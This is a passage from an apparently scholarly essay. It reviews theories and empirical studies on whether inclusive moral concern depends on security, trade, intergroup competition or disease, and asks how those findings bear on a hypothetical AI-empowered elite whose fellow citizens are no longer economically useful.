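2. The need for inclusion is greatest in places with severe conflict and poverty, where minorities face anything from discrimination to genocide.
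3. Life in those places is neither prosperous nor stable.
4. So inclusive attitudes are out of reach where people need them most, and for most practical purposes the conservatives are right.

This looks like a vicious circle, because inclusion requires the conditions it is supposed to bring about. Big cities, for example, tend to make people more liberal, but hostile groups have to settle many of their conflicts before they can build a big city together.

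Buchanan and Powell have a good answer to the first premise. They say that inclusion becomes *widespread and stable* only in good conditions, which allows for exceptions and fragile gains elsewhere. Conditions can also improve for reasons unrelated to moral attitudes, such as a better harvest or a new vaccine. Evoconservatives believe in a limit that remains after conditions improve, and Sauer's argument does not show that such a limit exists.

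The second premise assumes that the people who exclude and the people they exclude live in the same harsh conditions. That is often true in a civil war, but an AI-empowered elite could be secure while the people outside it were desperate. Inclusion would then matter most among the safest people, and the luxury-good hypothesis would not count against it.

Sauer thinks the circle can be escaped. One of his proposals is to rely less on empathy and more on emotions that are easier to redirect, especially disgust. People can lose their disgust at interracial marriage or at menstruating women, and can learn to feel it towards cruelty. He draws a parallel with shame, which kept men duelling in Europe and families binding girls' feet in China for centuries, until both customs disappeared within about a generation. But propagandists can redirect disgust too, as they did in Nazi Germany and Rwanda.

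His more important proposal is institutional bypassing, which means designing institutions that produce cooperation without requiring people to care more about one another. He compares this to the growth of knowledge. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the moon because science and the division of labour let them build on one another's work. Similarly, a market lets millions of people cooperate to make a pen, although most of them will never know or care who uses it. Elections give ambitious politicians a reason to serve the majority, because they need its votes to gain power.

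One objection is that markets and elections also change people's attitudes, so they do not bypass psychology. Sauer accepts this effect but regards it as a welcome extra. He says the cooperation comes first and does not depend on the change in attitudes.

Persson and Savulescu raise a more serious difficulty in their 2017 paper, which is that somebody has to want the institutions. Laws could force rich countries to do more about poverty and climate change, but in a democracy voters must first elect politicians who propose such laws. Sauer can reply that people often adopt an institution for selfish reasons and then find that it benefits others. This is plausible for markets, but less so for an institution whose whole purpose is to transfer resources to people who can give nothing back.

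Bypassing also protects only those who have something others want. A baker has a commercial reason to sell bread to a stranger, but none to feed one who has no money. A candidate has a reason to please anyone with a vote, employed or not. If people lost their economic value but kept their votes, elections would go on protecting them after markets stopped doing so.

### Norms that took millennia to build

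Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call its theory arguably the most persuasive naturalistic account of moral progress so far, but they think it leaves out most of the history. The plasticity model explains how people respond to their surroundings. Theorists of cultural evolution study how those surroundings came about, as people copied some norms, skills and technologies and abandoned others over many generations.

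Brownstein and Kelly believe that episodes like British abolitionism, which can look like sudden successes, developed over millennia. The campaigners relied on norms and informal institutions that people had built up over that time, mostly without any thought of ending slavery.

Brownstein and Kelly also find Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on explicit moral reasoning "overly intellectualized". Buchanan and Powell would not count the spread of inclusive values as moral progress proper if it happened without such reasoning, and Brownstein and Kelly see no good reason for this restriction. Buchanan and Powell reply that theories of cultural evolution neglect reflection on norms, and so cannot explain the most important inclusive changes. But those theories already include such reflection. In what theorists call guided variation, people deliberately devise new norms, and cultural selection then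 affects which of them spread.

A better defence of Buchanan and Powell is that accumulation alone does not explain why norms became more inclusive. They mention models by Boyd and Richerson in which punishment can keep almost any norm in place, whether or not it benefits the group. A society could therefore accumulate caste rules as easily as human rights. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report one explanation for the shift towards inclusive norms. Liberal norms may have spread because people like the protection that rights give them, and because liberal societies cooperate better and become richer. If this is right, an elite that got its protection and wealth from AI would have less reason to keep those norms.

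How much reasoning contributes to inclusive morality is still disputed. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a process in which people notice that they judge similar cases differently and then revise one judgment. For example, someone who condemns an insult to a friend but laughs at the same insult to a foreigner must find a relevant difference or change their mind. Buchanan and Powell find this account illuminating but incomplete, because people can also explain the inconsistency away. In the American South, white people who met a highly intelligent black person would sometimes say that the person must have white ancestry, and so kept their belief that black people in general were less intelligent.

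Another reason for doubt is the philosopher Andres Luco's observation, cited by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, that people often adopt progressive beliefs only after a change is under way. Reasoning may then justify and consolidate a change that it did not start. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues also raise the possibility that cultural evolution is too powerful for anyone to steer. The British abolitionists are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since they chose a goal and achieved it through a planned campaign, though they could not have done so in every society.

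Brownstein and Kelly add that concern for family, friends and neighbours is valuable in itself. They cite a survey of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries, in which strong social relationships were almost necessary for being very happy. The large markets and states that helped inclusive values spread may also have weakened local communities. This point is more moderate than the conservatives' claim that people can extend their concern only so far, since it implies that wider concern can involve losses but not that people are incapable of it.

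### Was war the origin of morality?

Evoconservatives, and to a large extent Buchanan and Powell, assume that morality developed amid war between bands. The evidence for this is thin. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that archaeologists have found no cave paintings of war and no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period when morality probably emerged. Few human remains of that age survive, so the absence proves little. Genetic data suggest that the human population held steady for much of the period. Constant warfare might explain this, but the philosopher Kim Sterelny points out that a harsh environment could too.

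The anthropologist Raymond Kelly thinks murder was common in the Pleistocene but war was not. He argues that spears made attacks on other groups too risky, and that only the surplus from farming allowed a society to "afford to have enemies for neighbours". Buchanan and Powell question his assumptions about how risky raids were and how reliably groups benefited from peace. But if he is right, surplus made war possible, which is a problem for any theory that prosperity makes people more inclusive.

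Clarke proposes that morality began with the care of children. In hunter-gatherer societies, children depend on others for food for about 15 years, yet women give birth every two to three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. A mother would often have had two or three dependent children at once and needed help from grandmothers, older siblings and unrelated members of the band. Carers had to control their impulses and work out what an infant wanted before it could speak. They also had to share food among people with very different needs, whereas hunters dividing a carcass could use a simpler rule of equal shares.

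Buchanan and Powell answer doubts about the war story mainly by arguing that war left traces in modern minds, above all favouritism towards one's own group. If children learn this favouritism, as Clarke thinks they may, it is not evidence of ancient warfare. In *Reply to Comments* (2019), Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that critics accuse them of accepting the standard story uncritically and of neglecting the role of women.

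Clarke admits that her alternative may make only a little difference. Early morality was probably parochial on either account, carers help only when their own circumstances allow it, and mothers can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens a child. But if morality began with care for the helpless, concern for people who cannot repay it is less anomalous. Once people no longer feared outsiders, they might have some inclination to care for dependent ones, whereas on the war story we would expect indifference.

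### If security or usefulness disappears

None of these writers makes a forecast in quite these terms, but each view suggests what to expect if one support for inclusion fails while institutions remain:

| View | Outsiders seem dangerous but remain useful | Outsiders seem harmless but are no longer useful |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive plasticity | Concern narrows, and people turn against inclusive institutions | Concern can survive if culture and moral reasoning support it |
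| Fixed limits | Institutions that demand more than group loyalty soon lose support | The same institutions lose support more slowly, because few people care enough to pay for them |
| Persson and Savulescu's layered concern | Hostility adds to existing partiality | Self-interested cooperation ends, and outsiders depend on whatever altruism has already spread to them |
| Sauer's institutional bypassing | Trade and elections continue to restrain people who dislike one another | Markets stop protecting outsiders, but elections protect those who can vote |
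| Brownstein and Kelly's cultural evolution | Established norms slow the decline, though a lasting threat could reverse the gains | Norms persist through habit and enforcement, then change as people copy new ones |

Brownstein and Kelly do not expect norms to withstand everything. They warn that, if the plasticity theory is broadly right, climate change could be a disaster for moral progress, because it would make life harsher and leave people feeling even less secure.

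The views are hardest to tell apart in the first few years after outsiders stop being useful. Welfare payments could continue because people care about the recipients, because politicians need their votes, or because nobody has yet changed the law. A better test would come when those in power could cut the payments without losing an election or breaking an established norm. If they still chose to pay, that would be strong evidence against the fixed-limits view, and Sauer's institutions would not explain the choice.

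## The view that trade with strangers widens moral concern

Buchanan and Powell list opportunities to cooperate with outsiders among several conditions that favour inclusion. On the interdependence view, those opportunities are the main cause of inclusion.

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, quotes Montesquieu's 1748 claim that "wherever there is commerce, there the ways of men are gentle", and finds the same idea in the Greek orator Libanius, fourteen centuries earlier. A weak version of this view is only that people have a strategic reason not to attack those they trade with.

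The stronger version is that trade changes what people think is right. Someone who buys a cow from a stranger can't tell whether it is sick, and no contract covers every way a seller might cheat. If people were honest only when watched, many profitable exchanges would never happen. People who live by such exchanges therefore need a norm of honesty that holds when nobody is looking, and once they have it they may apply it to people from whom they expect nothing. Researchers call fairness, trust and cooperation toward strangers impersonal prosociality. This view predicts more of it where market integration is higher, meaning where people rely more on buying and selling, especially with strangers.

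### The ultimatum and dictator games

Much of the evidence comes from two games played for real money. In one, the ultimatum game, two anonymous players divide a sum of money. The proposer offers the responder a share, say 20 coins out of 100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other 80. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

A responder who cared only about money would accept 20, or even 1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expected this would offer 1. But many people reject offers they find insulting, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous. With some invented acceptance rates, the proposer's average earnings would be:

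| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Here a proposer with no sense of fairness at all would offer 40. An ultimatum offer therefore mixes fairness with fear of rejection.

In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the second must accept the division, so the first doesn't have to fear rejection. A selfish dictator would give nothing, so any gift needs another explanation, such as a norm of fairness or a wish to look good to the experimenter. Because the recipient can neither punish the dictator nor withhold anything, this game is a better guide than the ultimatum game to how people treat those who have no leverage.

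### Fifteen societies

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran both games with about 2,100 people in 15 societies, including foragers, herders, small farmers and wage workers. They also ran a third game, in which a bystander could pay to punish a stingy player. The stake was roughly a day's local wage. To measure market integration, the researchers estimated the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted, gathered or fished. The average was zero among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, and 100 per cent in a small town in Missouri.

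In the dictator game, players gave away an average of 26 per cent of the stake among the Hadza and 47 per cent in Missouri. With differences such as income, wealth and education held constant, communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, depending on the game. At that rate, a community that bought all its food would offer about 10 to 17 points more than one that bought none. People who followed a world religion also tended to offer more, though not in every game.

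This is a substantial effect, and it counts against the view that markets make people selfish. But the recipients were anonymous members of the player's own community, so larger gifts are evidence of fairness to people one doesn't know personally, rather than of concern for an outgroup. The sample also had only 15 societies, and many other things tend to change when markets arrive, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of trade.

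### How fairness could pay its way

Henrich and colleagues explain their result by cultural evolution. If the people of one village cheat strangers whenever they can and those of another deal honestly, outside traders learn to avoid the first and return to the second, which grows richer. Its neighbours copy its habits, or move there and adopt them, and parents teach their children what seems to work. After some generations honesty towards strangers has spread, although nobody needs to have understood why it was profitable. Children learn that cheating is wrong without learning the commercial reason for the norm.

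The same reasoning predicts that people who can rely on something other than strangers will develop a different morality. Writing for the IMF (2025), the economist Benjamin Enke reports that societies with looser kinship networks tend to have more universalist values, extending fairness to strangers as well as relatives. People whose extended family supplies credit, labour and protection have less need of outsiders. In a review of research on universalism, Enke describes an emerging consensus that differences between groups are partly functional, because morality evolved to support cooperation in economic production. If that is right, it is a reason to worry about people who no longer take part in production.

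The historian Thomas Haskell proposed a different link between markets and morality in his two-part 1985 essay, *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility*. He saw the market as a form of social discipline as well as an economic mechanism, a thesis that Dissent's *The Gospel of Wealth* calls quite controversial. Haskell began by noting that people let strangers starve without feeling like killers. Most of his readers could have sold some possessions, flown to a famine and saved someone's life, but they did not feel guilty for staying home because such a trip was far from anything people ordinarily did. He argued that people feel responsible for distant suffering only when they know a way to relieve it, and that way is so familiar that not using it seems like a choice.

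He argued that commerce made such methods familiar. A merchant who promised to deliver goods in a year had to keep his word and think through the remote consequences of his actions. People with these habits began to see distant evils, including slavery, as things they could affect and were therefore responsible for.

Haskell's argument is the most hopeful form of the interdependence view for people with nothing to sell, because the sufferer doesn't have to be a trading partner. Concern depends on how easily others can help, and a very rich elite could help very easily. The weakness is that slave traders were also merchants who kept their contracts and planned years ahead, and the Dutch Republic, the most commercial society of the seventeenth century, produced hardly any movement against slavery. The historian David Brion Davis, who replied to Haskell in 1987, thought that class interest influenced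 which kinds of suffering reformers noticed. Market discipline may enable people to take responsibility for distant strangers without determining which strangers they choose.

### Does trade come first?

Markets and fairness might be correlated because fair-minded societies attract trade, rather than because trade makes people fairer. Three studies try to address this problem, and each has a different weakness.

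Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies, using Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of 2,564 motifs. Enke counted how many of 30 concepts related to trade and money appeared in each society's tales, and did the same for universalist ideas such as justice and tolerance and for group-based ones such as family, homeland and obedience. Societies one standard deviation higher on the market index were about 0.4 standard deviations higher in universalism. Markets also predicted universalism among neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Societies whose stories mentioned schools and teachers more often were, if anything, less universalist, so modernisation alone doesn't explain the result.

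To separate cause from effect, Enke looked for circumstances that encouraged trade but that a society's morals could not have produced. He chose nearness to ancient trade routes and a varied local ecology, since people in different landscapes have different goods to exchange. The part of market activity that these circumstances predicted was again associated with universalism, and the estimated effect was three to four times as large as the simple correlation. The estimate could be larger because noise in the folklore index hides part of the true relationship in the simple correlation. It could also be larger because trade routes changed people's morals in ways other than through market activity. Enke took his data on routes from a study of how trade helped Islam to spread, and a religion preached to all peoples might teach universalism directly. The word counts also ignore context, so a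 tale that ridicules a generous fool counts as one about generosity. Enke calls the causal evidence tentative, which seems right.

The Greenland experiment in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2022) compares people who live in the same place. Its 543 participants came from 13 villages where some residents take part in the market economy and others do not. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), each player rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning more for a higher number. Researchers could not detect individual lies, but a group average well above what chance would produce indicates that some players lied. In some versions, a lower report gave money to someone else, either a fellow villager or an outsider.

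Market participants behaved more honestly towards anonymous others, and treated villagers and outsiders alike. The other players cheated less when the loss fell on a fellow villager, but not when it fell on an outsider. Differences in upbringing, kinship, religion or contact with the wider world did not explain the gap. The market participants' equal treatment of outsiders is closer to inclusive morality than anything in the dictator games, since the outsider could offer the player nothing in return. However, nobody assigned these Greenlanders to the market, so those who were already comfortable with strangers may have been more likely to enter it.

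Ethiopian history comes closer to random assignment. In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Rustagi (2023) studied the Arsi Oromo, who had no markets until Emperor Menelik II conquered them in the 1890s. Menelik built garrisons in unpopulated places that were easy to defend. The soldiers attracted trade, and after his death in 1913 the garrisons became market towns. The Arsi had settled by clan long before and rarely moved, so some groups ended up near a market and others several hours' walk away, for reasons unrelated to their morals.

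Rustagi compared people from the same clan who used the same market. The average walk to market was 2.85 hours. In an anonymous game about a shared fund, the correlation between a person's contributions and their partner's was 0.16 lower for people who lived about 1.1 hours further away, against an average of about 0.5. These people also spent 6 fewer hours a month patrolling their group's common forest, against an average of 28, and their groups were 22 percentage points less likely to have written rules against grazing there.

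Livestock markets had this effect, but markets for utensils and synthetic cloth did not. Trade in utensils and cloth requires little trust because buyers can see defects, such as a hole in a pot. People near a livestock market have to deal with strangers whose cattle may be sick, whereas those further away trade mostly with acquaintances whose reputations they know. Arsi traders also ask each other's clan when they meet, and if a man sells a cow that soon dies, the buyer's community can refuse to deal with his whole clan. Rustagi concludes that people learn to be trustworthy where trade would break down without trust. By that logic, people could buy everything they need without learning to be trustworthy if guarantees and inspectors replaced trust.

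Rustagi's evidence that markets affect conduct is the most convincing of the three, but not all of it is evidence of wider concern. Living near a market made the Arsi better citizens, which included being better at patrolling the forest, and the patrols exist mainly to keep out people from neighbouring groups.

### The mouse

The best-known evidence against the civilising effect of markets comes from the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013). They offered people in Germany €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. When participants decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money, compared with 75.9 per cent who were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less when buyers and sellers bargained over its life in a market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

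Later work undermined this interpretation. Rustagi reports that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) traced the erosion to repeated play. Traders faced the decision repeatedly, while people who decided alone faced it once. Traders therefore had more chances to give in, and giving in once was enough to kill a mouse. Even so, a trader in a large market has an excuse that a lone decision-maker lacks, namely that somebody else will make the deal if he doesn't.

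The two sides also measure different things. Henrich, Enke and Rustagi study how people treat someone they might deal with, whereas Falk and Szech study how the parties to a deal treat a third party it harms. The mouse has nothing to trade and cannot object, and in that respect it resembles a superfluous population more than any player in the dictator game does. Nearly half of the people who decided alone let it die for €10, though they all lived in one of the most market-integrated societies on earth. People value mice far less than human beings, so we can infer little from that share about how they would treat the unemployed. But a lifetime of dealing fairly with customers evidently does not make people protect those outside the deal.

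### When the trade stops

If market norms are habits, they should outlast the conditions that produced them. The best evidence on how long they last comes from India. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean because the pilgrimage to Mecca gave them access to a huge market that was closed to Hindus. European competition had ended this dominance by the early eighteenth century. Jha compared towns that had been medieval trading ports with otherwise similar towns, and found that the ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950. They were still about half as prone as the other towns between 1950 and 1995.

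Later trade does not explain the difference, because the 13 old ports that monsoon silt had closed to shipping by 1901 were about as peaceful as the other old ports. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than comparable towns, so neither wealth nor a lack of religious diversity explains their peace. Towns that became ports only under colonial rule were no more peaceful than others.

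In Jha's account, Hindus and Muslims remained useful to each other after medieval trade ended, because it left behind institutions that kept them in complementary lines of work. The tolerance that outlasted this trade by more than two centuries is therefore weaker support for the interdependence view than it first appears. The Bohras, Muslim traders with a long history in the port of Surat, specialised in goods such as hardware and leather, which caste Hindus tended to avoid. Their spiritual leader still directs many of their careers. One Bohra recalled that his brother, whose hardware shop in Mombasa was doing badly, asked permission to sell food instead and was told to stay in hardware. In 2005 Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the population in the old port districts, but close to 40 per cent of the small traders.

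The tolerance also did not always extend to everyone. A Bohra in Surat told Jha that the residents of an apartment complex refused to rent to him when he said he was Muslim, then welcomed him when he said he was a Bohra. The residents made an exception for a group they knew and valued.

In Jha's model of the medieval trade, peace lasts if each group supplies something the other can neither seize nor cheaply copy, and if both share the gains. Muslim trading networks met the first condition because nobody could seize them or easily build rivals. They met the second because Muslims competed with one another for business, which kept their prices down and spread the profits. Craft skills don't meet the first condition, because others can learn them. In medieval towns away from the ports, where Hindu and Muslim artisans competed for the same patrons, a tradition of skilled crafts was associated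 with more riots later on. Commercial minorities elsewhere have often suffered violence despite their usefulness. On this model, a machine that cheaply copies what a group can do removes the main protection that trade had given that group.

A norm of fairness might last at least a generation without direct experience of trade. Rustagi found that distance from a market mattered about equally at all ages, although older people had been going to market for longer, which suggests that parents pass the norm on. But the Arsi markets were still open, and the penalty for cheating there is the loss of future business. That would not deter someone who wants no future business. Only conscience, law and the opinion of peers would then hold the norm in place, and no study has yet followed a society through such a change.

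How long elites would keep giving out of conscience probably depends on how much they would have to give. Players in the dictator game in Missouri gave nearly half the stake to someone who could do nothing for them, which is evidence that people can be fair without getting anything in return. But they gave only once, out of a day's wage that the experimenters had just handed them. Supporting a population that no longer works would mean giving every year, out of wealth that the elites regard as their own.

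## Does competition between groups cause hostility?

According to realistic conflict theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Donald Campbell developed in the mid-twentieth century, competition for resources such as land or jobs is a main cause of hostility between groups. When one group's gain is the other's loss, members of each group come to see the other's success as a threat, and then begin to dislike and mistreat its members. Trade, by contrast, gives each side a reason to want the other to prosper.

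Many psychologists of the time traced prejudice to frustrations in a person's own life. Sherif objected that one person's frustration cannot make a group hostile to other groups unless other members share it and treat it as the group's concern. He also doubted that people who learn to cooperate within their group will then cooperate with outsiders. To test these ideas, he needed groups whose whole history he knew.

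### The camp at Robbers Cave

In 1954 Sherif's team ran a summer camp for 22 boys in Oklahoma. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* calls it one of the most cited studies in social psychology. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) explains that the researchers chose similar boys so that differences in background could not account for any hostility. The boys all came from stable middle-class families in the same city, did well at school and did not know one another. They thought it was an ordinary camp, but their counsellors were researchers who took notes out of sight.

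In the first stage, the researchers kept two groups apart and gave each one tasks that needed every member's help. Both groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, developed leaders, rules and places they regarded as their own.

In the second stage, the groups met in contests that only one could win. They were soon trading insults, and nearly all the boys named members of their own group as friends. They overestimated their teammates' performance and underestimated their rivals'. Solidarity within each group also grew. When the researchers took both groups to a crowded public beach, the boys kept almost entirely to their own group. They ignored the strangers there, with whom they had no quarrel, rather than showing them the hostility they showed their rivals.

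The third stage began with pleasant activities that required no cooperation, such as shared meals, a film and fireworks. The boys used these occasions for more insults. The researchers then introduced "superordinate goals", which both groups wanted badly and neither could reach alone, such as restoring the camp's drinking water. At first the boys cooperated on the task and then went back to quarrelling. Cooperation spread to other activities only after several such tasks. By the end, more boys had friends in the other group and fewer held a low opinion of it.

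The same boys became enemies and then made peace within three weeks, so their characters cannot explain the change. But the experiment had only one pair of groups, and no comparison pair without contests. Anything else that changed between the stages could have contributed, including the behaviour of the staff.

The writer Gina Perry has investigated the staff's part in the Robbers Cave experiment. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes a reunion of two of the Rattlers after 59 years. For a later book, she also interviewed Sherif's associates and used newly released records. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* says the camp was the last of three, after one in Connecticut in 1949 and one in New York State in 1953. Reviewing Perry's book for Australian Book Review, the psychologist Nick Haslam reports that the 1953 study was nearly identical to Robbers Cave, and that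 Sherif abandoned and suppressed it when it did not go to plan. Haslam adds that, in Perry's reconstruction, the research team engineered the group dynamics at Robbers Cave, whereas Sherif and colleagues had written that they only set the scene and left the initiative to the boys.

Nearly the same set-up did not produce hostility in 1953, so competition alone is not enough. Together, the two camps suggest that competition can make groups hostile when people in authority encourage it, which is a weaker claim than the textbook lesson. It is closer to Sherif's own view, since he rejected single-cause theories and counted leadership among the other influences. It also fits Buchanan and Powell's view that leaders often have to persuade people that they have enemies.

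### Four kinds of threat

The contests at Robbers Cave were real, and the boys could not miss them. Elsewhere people may compete without noticing it, or see a rival where there is none. In 2000 the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan proposed integrated threat theory, which makes perceived threat the direct cause of prejudice. *The Effect of Multicultural Attitudes and Perceived Intergroup Threat*, a study of attitudes to immigrants in Portugal, sets out its four types of threat:

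- **Realistic threat** is a danger to the group's material interests or safety, as when workers expect immigrants to take their jobs.
- **Symbolic threat** is a danger to the group's values and way of life, as when parents fear that newcomers will change what the local school teaches.
- **Intergroup anxiety** is unease about meeting members of the other group, who might reject, ridicule or exploit one.
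- **Negative stereotypes** are beliefs about the other group that lead people to expect bad behaviour from its members.

Later versions of the theory keep only realistic and symbolic threat.

If a town loses half its jobs, residents may conclude that immigrants competing for the remaining jobs endanger their livelihood, and come to resent them. Residents of a town with plenty of jobs could reach the same conclusion from a rumour. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* cites a German study in which people's attitudes depended on how many immigrants they believed there were, not the actual number. Actual conditions matter too, since the paper also cites evidence that a weak economy or a large minority population worsens attitudes.

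Symbolic threat can arise without material competition. An elite that no longer competed with anyone for work or income could still feel that other people's religion or politics endangered its way of life.

### Which comes first, threat or prejudice?

*Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) combined results from 95 samples and found that people who perceive more threat from a group tend to have a lower opinion of it. Besides the Stephans' four types of threat, the paper reviewed threats to a group's esteem and to its distinctiveness, the sense that it differs from other groups.

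This correlation could arise because threat makes people prejudiced, or because people who already dislike a group justify their dislike by calling the group dangerous. A third factor, such as a hostile newspaper, could also produce both the fear and the dislike. More surveys of the same kind would measure the correlation more precisely without showing which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change either the perceived threat or the prejudice and see whether the other changes too.

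In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, Walter Stephan and his colleagues had students read that an immigrant group posed realistic threats, symbolic threats, both or neither. Those who read about both had the most negative attitudes. In another of their experiments, descriptions that aroused anxiety about meeting foreign exchange students worsened attitudes towards those students, but empathising with them reduced the effect.

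Threat can also affect beliefs about rights. In *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants*, participants who read about a realistic or symbolic threat were much more worried than those who read about none. They also attributed human rights to migrants slightly less, with average scores of 4.60 after the realistic threat and 4.74 after the symbolic one, compared with 4.93 with no threat. These differences are small, but they concern migrants' moral standing, which is closer to inclusive morality than how much people like migrants in general.

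Other experiments created a dislike first and then measured perceived threat. During a computer task, American participants repeatedly saw the names of Eritrea and Mauritania, two countries most of them knew little about. One name appeared with pleasant pictures and words, the other with unpleasant ones, such as pictures of cockroaches or snakes. Participants later rated immigrants from the second country as a slightly greater threat to American jobs, safety and values, although they had learned nothing about either country. The researchers repeated the procedure with Guyana and Suriname, but gave some participants an article describing the disliked group as law-abiding and no burden on taxpayers. Those participants did not see the group as more threatening. People seem to use threat to justify a dislike as long as the threat is plausible.

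So threat and prejudice can each cause the other, at least briefly and in a laboratory. If the same happens outside the laboratory, people who despise a group will tend to find it dangerous, and then despise it more. This might continue even after the original danger is gone. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* followed people in Britain across two surveys. By the second, they saw the virus as less of a threat and avoided outgroups less, but were no less prejudiced. Two surveys cannot show what would happen over several years, but these give no reason to expect an elite to lose its contempt for other people as soon as it felt safe.

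### Common enemies and common tasks

A shared danger may bring two groups together. Sherif considered giving the Rattlers and Eagles a common enemy but decided against it, because that would only have produced a larger conflict. War, for example, can make people more cooperative with those on their own side, and a government that needs a mass army may grant its soldiers political rights.

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more or less violence in the same war. In games played for money or other rewards, those who had suffered more treated members of their own group more generously and cooperatively. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The effect on their treatment of outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations,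 which could easily be chance, though only four estimates were available.

One of these studies was of young street footballers in Sierra Leone, eight years after the civil war. In a dictator game, players who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They were also more likely to get a yellow or red card. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had often set neighbours against each other, people exposed to violence trusted others in their own village less. The effect was strongest where the opposing sides lived side by side. Which people a war brings together therefore depends on how the two sides were divided.

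The evidence that war makes people kinder has weakened since. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries. People exposed to violence joined more social groups but did not trust other people more. They were slightly more altruistic on average, but not in the studies best able to separate cause from correlation. Their greater hostility to former enemies and stronger attachment to their own side did hold up. Both effects were small, mostly around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, but showed little sign of fading with time.

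Barceló found hardly any effect on attitudes toward people not involved in the war, such as immigrants or same-sex couples. This supports the narrower reading of British abolition, that people withdraw concern only from the group they fear.

The line between hostility to an enemy and hostility to other outsiders is not always clear. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* used a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, and its abstract reports that exposure to armed conflict increased animosity towards minorities and support for right-wing ideology. Some of this may still be hostility to an enemy, since the main conflict was with Kurdish insurgents. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* studied 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq. They were less altruistic towards outsiders, men and younger people, all of whom they associated with danger, than towards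 members of their own group, women and the elderly. Exposure to war increased this bias, which could make them less willing to help a young man who had never fought, because he resembled people who had.

### Favouritism without a conflict

Rivera et al. (2024) note that Sherif and other early theorists expected liking for one's own group to go together with dislike of other groups. Both rose together among the boys at Robbers Cave, who were competing, but Tajfel's participants favoured their own group without any competition. Hostility depends largely on whether people believe that their interests conflict, so realistic conflict theory explains hostility better than it explains favouritism.

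An AI-empowered elite would not compete with other people for jobs, but the two groups could still disagree about who should own what the machines produce. If members of the elite regarded that wealth as theirs, they might see anyone who asked for a share as a rival, however poor or peaceful. Sherif's remedy would be hard to apply here because it requires a superordinate goal, one that neither group can reach alone. An elite that could get everything it wanted from its machines would share no such goal with the rest of the population, unless other people still controlled something it needed.

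## Does the threat of disease make people reject outsiders?

According to Buchanan and Powell, people also evolved to associate outsiders with infection. They cite more direct evidence for this than for the other dangers, a correlation between disease and ethnocentrism. If they are right, better medicine should by itself make people more inclusive, and an AI-empowered elite that no longer feared infection would have one less reason to exclude others.

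The psychologist Mark Schaller gave the name "behavioural immune system" to a proposed set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of infection in other people and motivate us to keep away from them. The ordinary immune system attacks germs that have already entered the body. In Scientific American, Schaller called the behavioural one "a kind of preventative medicine" and suggested that it helps to explain prejudice, including prejudice against foreigners.

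### Why outsiders might carry unfamiliar germs

*Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality* (Fincher and Thornhill, 2012) uses parasite-stress theory to explain why people would avoid even a healthy stranger. Parasites and their hosts evolve in response to each other locally, so the people of one valley develop defences against different strains from those in the next. A healthy visitor may therefore carry a parasite that the locals cannot resist. Geneticists have found at least 124 local strains of a single parasite, *Leishmania braziliensis*, across Peru and Bolivia, and neighbouring villages in Sudan differ in their immunity to related parasites. A visitor may also not know the local rules about hygiene and preparing food, some of which help to prevent disease.

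Fincher and Thornhill infer that where there is a lot of disease, people do best to stay near their birthplace, avoid outsiders and invest in relatives and neighbours who will feed them when they are ill. Where there is little disease, the same habits deprive people of trade, new ideas and marriage partners for little benefit. They call adjusting these habits to the local level of disease "adaptive plasticity", and suggest that people judge that level from how often they fall ill, the sick people they see and what others tell them.

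*Pathogens and Immigrants* (2019) collects several weak points in the biological argument. De Barra and Curtis doubt that outsiders' germs are generally more dangerous than local ones. A parasite adapted to the people of one valley may well spread less easily in the next. Our ancestors also rarely travelled far enough to meet people with radically different germs. And avoiding strangers gives little protection if one's cousin trades with them, because the cousin can bring the infection home. Whoever avoided the strangers would then fall ill without having gained from the trade.

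### Comparing countries

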